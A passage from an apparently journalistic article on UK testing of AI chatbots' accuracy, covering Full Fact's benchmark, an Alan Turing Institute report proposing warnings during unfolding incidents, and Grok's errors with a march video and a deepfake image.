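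The British government has its own reasons to want such tests. At the end of January 2026 it announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to develop AI assistants for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Elena Simperl, the ODI's director of research, called for more independent benchmarks and public testing. Dudfield said that the UK "may be adopting AI faster than it is learning how to use ...", and that its regulation currently consists more of principles than of detailed rules. Until there are detailed rules, testers like Full Fact have to rely mainly on publicity. Full Fact notes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for new global standards.

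### Warnings while an incident is unfolding

Full Fact's benchmark leaves out breaking news. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security proposed safeguards for chatbots' handling of such news in a report published on 11 February 2026, when Full Fact's trial was just beginning. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, the centre's main recommendations are that chatbots should automatically flag the limits of their fact-checking, especially after a major incident, and that a pop-up should warn users not to rely on the results while the incident is still unfolding.

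The researchers based this partly on Grok's mistakes. Its false claim about a police video of the Unite the Kingdom march received two million views, and it treated a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as authentic. The report recommends that the government prepare a crisis plan for such episodes. Horton (2026) adds in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the plan should include clear protocols for responding when people use AI to manipulate public understanding.

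A pop-up would suit many of the claims in Full Fact's trial. It could have appeared after the arson attack in Golders Green, for example. It would also be much easier to introduce than a reliable detector of fake images.

Deciding when to remove the warning would be harder. The video of the 2020 market fire was circulating as an attack on Tel Aviv more than three months after the strike on the school in Minab, and users would probably have stopped noticing a warning shown for that long. No warning would have appeared for the fake cost of living protest, which wasn't tied to any emergency. A more precise approach would be for the chatbot to say in its answer that none of the sources it found had examined the picture.
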